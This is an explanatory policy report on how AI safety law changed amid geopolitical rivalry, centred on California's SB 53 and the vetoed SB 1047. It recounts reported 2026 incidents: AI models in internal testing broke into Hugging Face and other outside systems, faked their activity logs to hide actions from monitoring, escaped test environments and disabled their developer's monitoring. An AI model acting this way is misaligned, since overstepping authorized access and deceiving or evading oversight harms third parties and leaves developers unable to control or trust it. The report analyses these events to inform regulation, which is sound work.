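# AI safety rules that tightened despite geopolitical competition since 2024

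## Why would rivalry between states loosen AI safety rules, and what would count against that?

AI safety rules are legal duties meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. They apply to the companies that build or offer those systems. A rule may require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, to report accidents to a public authority, or to keep a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm. Governments began to pursue such rules seriously after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the same years, the United States and China came to treat AI as a source of national power. Many officials, executives and scholars expected this rivalry to work against the rules, because they thought a government that feared falling behind would not burden its own developers.

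AI safety rules have both tightened and loosened since January 2024. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on the most powerful models, the European Union and South Korea brought binding AI laws into effect, and several governments acted on chatbots that children use as companions. Meanwhile, the US federal government dropped safety duties and tried to override state laws, and the EU postponed part of its act.

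Much of this law concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that developers train with very large amounts of computing power. Legislators measure that computing power by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 FLOP, which would take a machine doing a billion billion operations a second about three years. Preemption, another recurring term, means that federal law overrides state law.

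### The argument from rivalry

In a race to the bottom, each government weakens its rules for fear of losing business to others with weaker ones. The idea comes from the late 1800s, when US states competed to attract corporations, according to Wikipedia's *Race to the bottom*. With AI, governments also fear that even if no company moves abroad, their developers could fall behind those in a country with weaker rules, which would then gain whatever military and economic power comes with better AI.

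In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes how politicians use this fear and criticizes the belief behind it, which Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice. According to this belief, every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any risk that near-term oversight could remove, so a government should delay or weaken its rules until its lead is secure. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the belief is false and that when every major power acts on it, all of them end up exposed to the same unsafe systems.

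Most of the examples are American. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that February that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made the argument most directly, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones. He wrote that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that obviously it would not. Sacks overlooked China's own rules, which had required security assessments and algorithm filings for generative AI services since August 2023.

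Companies made the same case in submissions to the White House in March 2025. OpenAI argued that US state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says companies and security officials have also cited the race with China to argue against antitrust and privacy rules.

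In *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which set out to curb US state AI laws, President Trump declared the country "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and concluded that its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". In environmental law, the legal scholar Engel notes, the usual argument for federal power is that it stops states from undercutting one another. The administration instead wanted federal power to stop states from being too strict.

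Trump was still making the argument in September 2026, after the head of the AI developer Anthropic had called for a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump told reporters, according to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Yet even his government, which makes the argument most bluntly, does not fully act on it. Trump also conceded a need for some regulation, and in June he had signed an order that Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, read as a shift toward federal oversight.

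Abiri finds a similar but narrower pattern in Beijing. Between the draft and the final version of its 2023 rules on generative AI, the Chinese government dropped blanket licensing before release and an unrealistic clause on accuracy. It kept the filings, the security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese officials deliberate in private, so outsiders have to infer the motive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But they worry that American talk of a race may start one, and that a race between countries is hard to stop. No authority can impose one rule on both Washington and Beijing, as a government can on everyone inside its own country.

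### Two countries and one rule

Scholars have traditionally modelled the race to the bottom as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether that logic holds depends on the payoffs.

Suppose two countries each decide whether to adopt a safety rule. A country that adopts it gains b from the harm it avoids. If only one country adopts the rule, that country also loses c because its developers fall behind, and the other gains g. If neither adopts it, neither gets ahead and both end up with zero.

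| Own choice / rival's choice | Payoff | b = 2, c = g = 3 | b = 2, c = g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict / strict | b | 2 | 2 |
| Strict / lax | b − c | −1 | 1 |
| Lax / strict | g | 3 | 1 |
| Lax / lax | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If c and g are both 3, a country with a strict rival gets 3 by being lax and 2 by being strict. With a lax rival, it gets 0 by being lax and −1 by being strict. Each country does better by being lax whatever the other does, so both end up with 0, although both would get 2 if they were strict. If c and g are both 1, being strict gets a country 2 rather than 1 when its rival is strict, and 1 rather than 0 when its rival is lax, so both countries adopt the rule. Rivalry still harms a lone strict country, but the harm is smaller than the rule's benefit.

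In general, a country does better with lax rules against a strict rival when g exceeds b, and against a lax rival when c exceeds b. One condition can hold without the other. With b = 2, c = 3 and g = 1, each country will be strict if it expects the other to be strict, and lax otherwise. With b = 2, c = 1 and g = 3, the stable outcome is one strict country and one lax one. Rivalry could therefore produce strict rules in the EU and lax ones in the US, so that contrast is not proof that rivalry has no effect.

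Much of Abiri's case against the Regulation Sacrifice is that c and g are small. He argues that the belief needs three premises: the lead gained from lax rules must last, rules must slow developers appreciably, and being first must add more security than hasty deployment takes away. He disputes the first by citing Stanford's AI Index. On a public ranking in which users vote between models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If an advantage disappears within months, g cannot be large. But the same figures can support the opposite conclusion, which Sacks drew from DeepSeek, since a close race makes every month of delay seem to matter more.

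For the second premise, Abiri relies heavily on evidence from other industries. For example, British financial firms won authorisation 40% faster when they first tested products under the regulator's supervision. His evidence from AI itself is more mixed. China's security assessment held back ERNIE Bot, Baidu's chatbot, for about six months, but once developers had standardised their paperwork, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks. Only the longer delay is significant in this field, so how much a rule slows developers seems to depend a good deal on how well the regulator runs it.

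Legislation, though, depends on the values of c and g that officials believe in. "Whoever wins AI wins" is a claim about g, because if the first country to arrive takes everything, no ordinary b can match it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes perception in its model. Two countries are working toward AI that could replace human thinking in most tasks, and each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to limiting risk. If the perceived advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, both tend to accelerate. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

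A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a formula for when the risk of building AI outweighs the value of winning. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and p the chance that it does. Building while the rival holds back is worth (1 − p)W − pD. This falls below zero, the value of mutual restraint, once p exceeds W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%, and above it two governments that trusted each other would both hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence poses this kind of trust dilemma.

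These models are about whether to build or how fast, but most safety statutes require much less than a halt. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident is a small burden for a developer, so these duties should be closer to the case where c and g are 1, although their benefit may also be modest.

### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim that rivalry loosens AI safety rules is that competition makes all countries relax their rules across the board. The abstract of Abiri's paper comes close to this, describing nations that "rush to eliminate safeguards that might slow progress", and so does the title of the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*. Other outcomes are possible. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to compete through the design of their rules, with like-minded countries pushing for common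 ones. Some theories also hold that a large market can lead other countries to tighten their rules.

A single competing government that adds a binding safety duty and keeps it would clearly disprove the claim that rivalry loosens safety rules in every country. A defender of the claim could exclude California, with some justification, because it is not a country and conducts no rivalry with Beijing. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all based there, so if fear of China governs American rule-making, it should affect California's rules too. The EU and South Korea are clearer tests.

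The more careful version of the claim is that rules loosen on average. Kraus (2025) defends a similar claim in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, writing that efforts to reduce risk survive but are "increasingly the exception rather than the norm". Refuting it would require showing that tightenings match or outweigh loosenings, but there is no neutral unit for comparing them, since one federal repeal can reach more developers than several state statutes.

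Much of Kraus's evidence concerns tone. A 2025 G7 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety", and Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, but neither change released any company from a legal duty. The European Commission's withdrawal of a directive on AI liability is closer to loosening a rule, but the directive was still only a proposal. The exceptions Kraus lists include 18 new Californian laws. He was writing in August 2025, a month before California adopted its law on frontier models.

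The claim that rivalry makes rules weaker than they would otherwise have been is the hardest to test, because it could be true even if every country tightened its rules. Suppose a government chooses a level of strictness s, and the rule's net value is 4s − s², since each further step adds less than the last. The government will choose s = 2. If rivalry lowers that value by 1 per unit of strictness, the value becomes 3s − s² and the best choice drops to 1.5. A country that started at 1 would still tighten its rules, but they would be half a unit weaker than without rivalry.

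Nobody can observe what AI safety rules would look like without rivalry between states. But researchers can find duties that appear in a draft and not in the final text, and a legislator or governor who cites foreign competition as the reason for the cut. The claim that rivalry loosens rules would be weaker if duties survived even though opponents invoked China, or if lawmakers cut them for other reasons, such as the cost to small firms.

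However, governments that cite rivalry can have other motives too. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and proposed self-regulation instead, so that European companies could have a voice in "the global race of AI". Kraus points out that France itself had proposed covering such models 18 months earlier. In the meantime the French developer Mistral had raised 105 million euros, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, had warned that the act could kill the company. This makes it hard to separate rivalry between countries from Mistral's own interest, which may well have been presented as rivalry.

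Research on pollution control offers a sharper test. In a race to the bottom, governments follow competitors that are laxer but not those that are stricter. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, found this asymmetry in how US states enforced federal mining and air pollution rules over 35 years, so the mechanism does operate in some fields. A handful of governments and three years are too few to repeat the study for AI, but it is still informative to check whether a government loosened its rules after a rival did or had already begun to.

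Officials' own accounts of their motives can also help. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* drew on a survey of state environmental managers and found them sensitive to the effects of their decisions on industry. An anonymous survey is better evidence of motive than a senator's press release, but most of the available statements on AI are more like the press release. Proving that a race occurred also wouldn't show whether the laxer rules are worse, so the legal scholar Swire distinguishes a race to laxity from a race to undesirability.

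### What counts as a tightening

A tightening is a change that adds a binding safety duty, widens who is bound, raises penalties or begins enforcement. A loosening removes, narrows or postpones a duty, or stops its enforcement. Five questions help to tell how much any given measure amounts to:

- Is it binding?
- Does it add a duty that developers did not have before?
- Is it in force?
- Does it carry penalties?
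- Has an authority enforced it?

Few AI laws get a yes on all five questions. Some have passed but not taken effect. Others are in force but still in a grace period, during which the authority imposes no fines. A lack of enforcement is weak evidence in a law's first months and stronger evidence after some years, particularly if known violations have gone unpunished.

Voluntary pledges don't count as tightened safety rules, because they can lapse and may require little of those who sign them. Leading AI companies signed an accord at the 2024 Munich Security Conference to protect elections from AI-generated deception. It expired at the end of that year, and there was no effort to replace it at the next conference. Governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in 2023, and Abiri reads it as containing only one binding commitment, which is to meet again.

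Export controls on advanced chips are binding, but they do not count as safety rules either. They limit what a rival can buy but leave domestic developers free to train and release what they like. A government trying to win an AI race would tighten these controls, so counting them would treat a result of rivalry as evidence that rivalry does not loosen safety rules.

By this measure, there was little AI safety regulation in 2024. No US federal statute governed the safety of frontier models, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation judged President Biden's October 2023 order the most substantial federal attempt to regulate AI, despite its limited impact. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a frontier safety bill, while Colorado's signed a law on algorithmic discrimination. The EU adopted its AI Act that year, but most of its duties had yet to take effect. China had binding rules, with a strong emphasis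 on political content. Many of the other rules for developers of the most capable models were voluntary, including the G7's code of conduct on testing and cybersecurity. This low starting point affects any count of later changes, because governments had few duties to repeal and even a modest statute counts as tightening where there was no law before.

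## What does California's SB 53 require of frontier AI developers?

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they have published, and report serious incidents to the state. It was the first US state law aimed specifically at the most advanced models (Tran, 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). It does not set a standard for how safe a model must be or let officials block a release.

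### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, a much more demanding bill than SB 53, in February 2024. Both houses passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He then asked a group of researchers and policy experts for recommendations, which they published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

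SB 53 follows the principle of "trust but verify", which Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Developers hold much of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own safeguards but makes them disclose the evidence so that public bodies can check it. The approach is also meant to gather evidence for later laws.

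Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around these recommendations in July 2025. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented it as a disclosure requirement for the largest AI companies. He narrowed it again in early September. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030, reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

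The opponents were mostly companies and their trade associations. OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against the bill, according to Tran, and Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) likewise attributes the bill's weakening to industry lobbying. The first of the act's sixteen opening findings is that California leads the world in AI, but none of them mentions China or any other foreign rival.

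Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto. In the title of his announcement, he described the law as "advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry" (Governor of California, 2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

### Which developers and which dangers

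California's SB 53, reproduced in full by GovBuddy (*SB 53*, 2025), sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. This total covers all of the model's training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of adjusting a model after its main run. A model whose first run took 8 × 10^25 operations is under the threshold, but another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring it to 1.1 × 10^26, and the law would then apply.

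A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a frontier model or starts a training run intended to produce one. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers.

The act is concerned with catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

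- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

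Developers must report critical safety incidents, which the act defines more narrowly than the name suggests. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
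- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable under SB 53 before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to injury or catastrophe. This gap is strange given US concern about losing an AI race. It exists partly because the September amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The state also judged that a 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

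### The duties

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write and publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight.

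The act doesn't specify what a developer must commit to on any of these topics, so modest commitments could meet the requirement. But a developer violates the act if it doesn't follow its own framework. The legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 made the commitments in them enforceable. A developer can still weaken its commitments, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

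Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only list basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They may include all of this in the system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a model.

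A powerful model could be dangerous before its release, for example if a company lets it work on the company's own systems. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, although an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public.

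A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymized summary of the incidents every year.

The office may also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Tran sees this as a new form of "cooperative AI federalism". The provision covers only incident reporting, so a developer that used it would still have to meet California's requirements for a framework and a transparency report.

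The act also bars false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under the act.

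### One model from training to release

Suppose a company earned $800 million in 2025 and begins a training run in March 2026 that it plans to take to 2 × 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer from the first day, because the act counts intended computing power. It needs a framework and must tell the relevant staff about their rights as whistleblowers. Its duties for the partly trained model are less clear, because the framework has to cover "frontier models" and the act defines those as models that have already passed 10^26 operations.

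The training run ends in June, and the company's engineers start using the model to write code. The company doesn't owe a transparency report yet, because it hasn't deployed the model, which would mean making it available to a third party. But if the company assesses the catastrophic risk of using the model internally, it must send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services. In August the company lends the model to an outside laboratory for testing, which still doesn't count as deployment because the main purpose is evaluation.

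Suppose a company's staff discover on September 1 that its model has been falsifying logs during ordinary work to hide its actions from the company's monitoring. If the behavior shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the company must report it by September 16. It would not have to report the same behavior in an exercise staged to tempt the model. The company itself makes the first judgment about whether the increase in risk is material.

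The company must publish the full transparency report by the time it starts selling access to the model in October. If it releases a substantially modified version in December, it must publish another. If its 2025 revenue had been only $300 million, it would still have had to publish the short report, file the incident report and provide the whistleblower protections, but it would not have needed a framework or summaries of internal risk. If its revenue then passed $500 million during 2026, the heavier requirements would begin in January 2027.

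### The dispute over whistleblowers

The state has few ways of its own to find out whether a company is following its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic means of verification, so enforcement will rely on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. This reliance on tips makes it important which employees can safely speak up.

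SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. In court, an employee need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

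These protections are strong, but few people qualify for them. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell criticizes late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards. The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) support the criticism about eligibility, since "employee" became "covered employee" late in the process. Contractors lost their protection. The same amendments also extended the ban on retaliation from large developers to all frontier developers.

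The best reply to the criticism is that the act preserves California's general whistleblower law for everyone else. That law protects an engineer who trains models but has no safety role from retaliation for reporting that the company has broken SB 53. But it covers only reports of legal violations. Neither law protects the engineer for reporting a grave danger that breaks no rule, which is quite possible because SB 53 lets companies write their own rules. SB 1047 would have protected any employee who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had complied with every law.

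### What the veto removed

The enrolled text of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) regulated models themselves as well as developers' paperwork. Before training a model, a developer had to have a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training, testing or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or other harm of comparable severity.

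| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required |
| Release of a risky model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
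| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general could seek damages | No general duty of care and no new claim for damages from harm |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents |

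SB 1047's penalties were much larger than SB 53's. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 10% is $10 million and 30% is $30 million. SB 1047 reserved those sums for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 53's smaller penalty can also apply to a missing document. SB 1047 also defined incidents more broadly, including the theft or escape of a model's weights whenever this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

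SB 53 counts as a tightening because California had no earlier statute on catastrophic risk from frontier models. The legislature had been willing to go much further a year earlier with SB 1047, but that bill never became law. ARI quotes Newsom as conceding that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

### The 2026 session

Lawmakers took up verification again in 2026, and Newsom signed two bills on September 9. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a category of state-approved assessors called independent verification organizations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the approval criteria, including expertise and independence from the companies under review. A developer may pay its assessor, but the fee can't depend on the result.

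Developers do not have to hire an auditor. Senator Jerry McNerney's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary. Developers have one legal incentive to use it. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit done to the state's standards, although the audit does not settle the case.

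From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 allows only people on a state registry to sell or carry out audits of whether an AI system's controls meet state law, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. Lawmakers softened this bill as well. An earlier version would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it.

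SB 813 adds no binding duty for developers, so this report does not count it as a tightening. AB 1405 creates binding duties for auditors, but they do not take effect for another two years. Both laws could matter more if a later law makes audits compulsory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she expects a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI welcomed the two laws but said it would rather have the federal government require independent assessments. Newsom also called for "robust, national regulations" in a statement published in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

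Neither law changed SB 53's duties. In August, OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It made the request only about a week before the legislature's final vote on SB 813, and there is no sign that lawmakers acted on it. In November, Singer and colleagues wrote that California still needed to secure, among other things, better reporting of serious incidents.

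## What happened when SB 53 met its first serious incidents?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also broken into outside systems.

Constantin reported that none of these events triggered SB 53, which had been in force for just over six months. On August 10, the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

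### Why the attack was not reportable

Snow is quoted stating a conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. A few weeks earlier, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had analyzed the definition of a critical safety incident. Their analysis shows how the state could have reached its answer, although they thought the matter unclear.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 require actual harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control. This attack fits none of them because it caused no reported injuries and only limited financial loss. California's attorney general later described it as a loss of control, but SB 53 requires an injury for that category.

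That leaves deception by a model, which has three conditions, all of which must hold:

- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but hard to establish. The models may simply have used every available means to finish their task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did.
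- **The deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time, but of hacking skill in a closed environment. It had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company, so this condition was arguably met.
- **The behavior demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy, because an attack with no injuries and limited costs is a long way from mass casualties.

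The evidence on deception grew stronger after Snow spoke. In late August the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had permitted. They found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deception aimed at monitoring. If so, the case for not reporting now depends mostly on the condition about catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services held to its position in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

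Arnold and Llerena object mainly that the test is circular, because people usually can't tell whether an incident shows increased risk without the details that a report is meant to supply. They add that a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary. The public would not have seen it either, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests, as CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect.

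### OpenAI's request and the argument over SB 1047

On August 21, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It asked for the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

The request was narrower than it sounds. Constantin reports that OpenAI defined the relevant conduct as bypassing a third party's security controls and compromising its confidential information. This definition closely matches the attack on Hugging Face, but it would probably not cover a model that disabled its own developer's monitoring. In early October, OpenAI reported that models it used internally had been able to disable such monitoring.

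State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that critics had dismissed the risks behind SB 1047, his vetoed bill, as science fiction, and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". Eight California members of Congress had called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in a 2024 letter to Governor Newsom. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said after the attack that they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level.

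Wiener also believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, which is plausible because that bill did not always require an injury. But it did require an incident to demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, which is close to the condition in SB 53 that Arnold and Llerena found hardest to satisfy. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could have made much the same argument under either bill.

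The annual audits that SB 1047 would have required are a stronger reason to think the veto mattered. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI let them, and they accepted its conditions. They examined 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An auditor required by law would have had a better chance of asking what OpenAI knew in May, though an annual audit might still have come too late to prevent anything.

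Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Wiener, who was then running for Congress with support from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, joined other lawmakers on September 3 in calling for leading developers to slow down. He did not call for a pause, saying that anyone can already download countless open models, many of them developed overseas. This was one of the few times foreign AI came up in the debate, and it concerned a halt to development rather than a duty to report.

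### From investigation to lawsuit

In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in early September.

Bonta had broader powers than those in SB 53. He said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also had a binding agreement with OpenAI from 2025, when he cleared its corporate restructuring. The agreement's security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

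In late September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta wanted more detail on the security of the company's models and the risks they posed. The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly widening its own probe at the same time.

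On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers the public.

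The state mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had them under control. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that for several weeks OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its models had escaped the test environment, and that it broke its own internal policies. He also says the company told his office that it had lost control of its models more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it responded to his subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

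Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates, and he wants the company to give up profits from the practices he describes, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, as Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so 400 violations at the lower rate would equal one maximum penalty under the newer act. The total will therefore depend heavily on how the court counts violations, and an order to change practices could matter more than the penalties.

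OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its published technical report, the independent investigation it had commissioned and the safeguards it had since strengthened. It complained about unequal treatment among developers rather than competition with China.

By early December the case was less than three weeks old, and the state's claims were still allegations. The suit is a tightening in that California has begun suing over unsafe testing of AI models. But the laws cited on its title page are much older than SB 53 and apply to all kinds of businesses.

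### The rest of the first year

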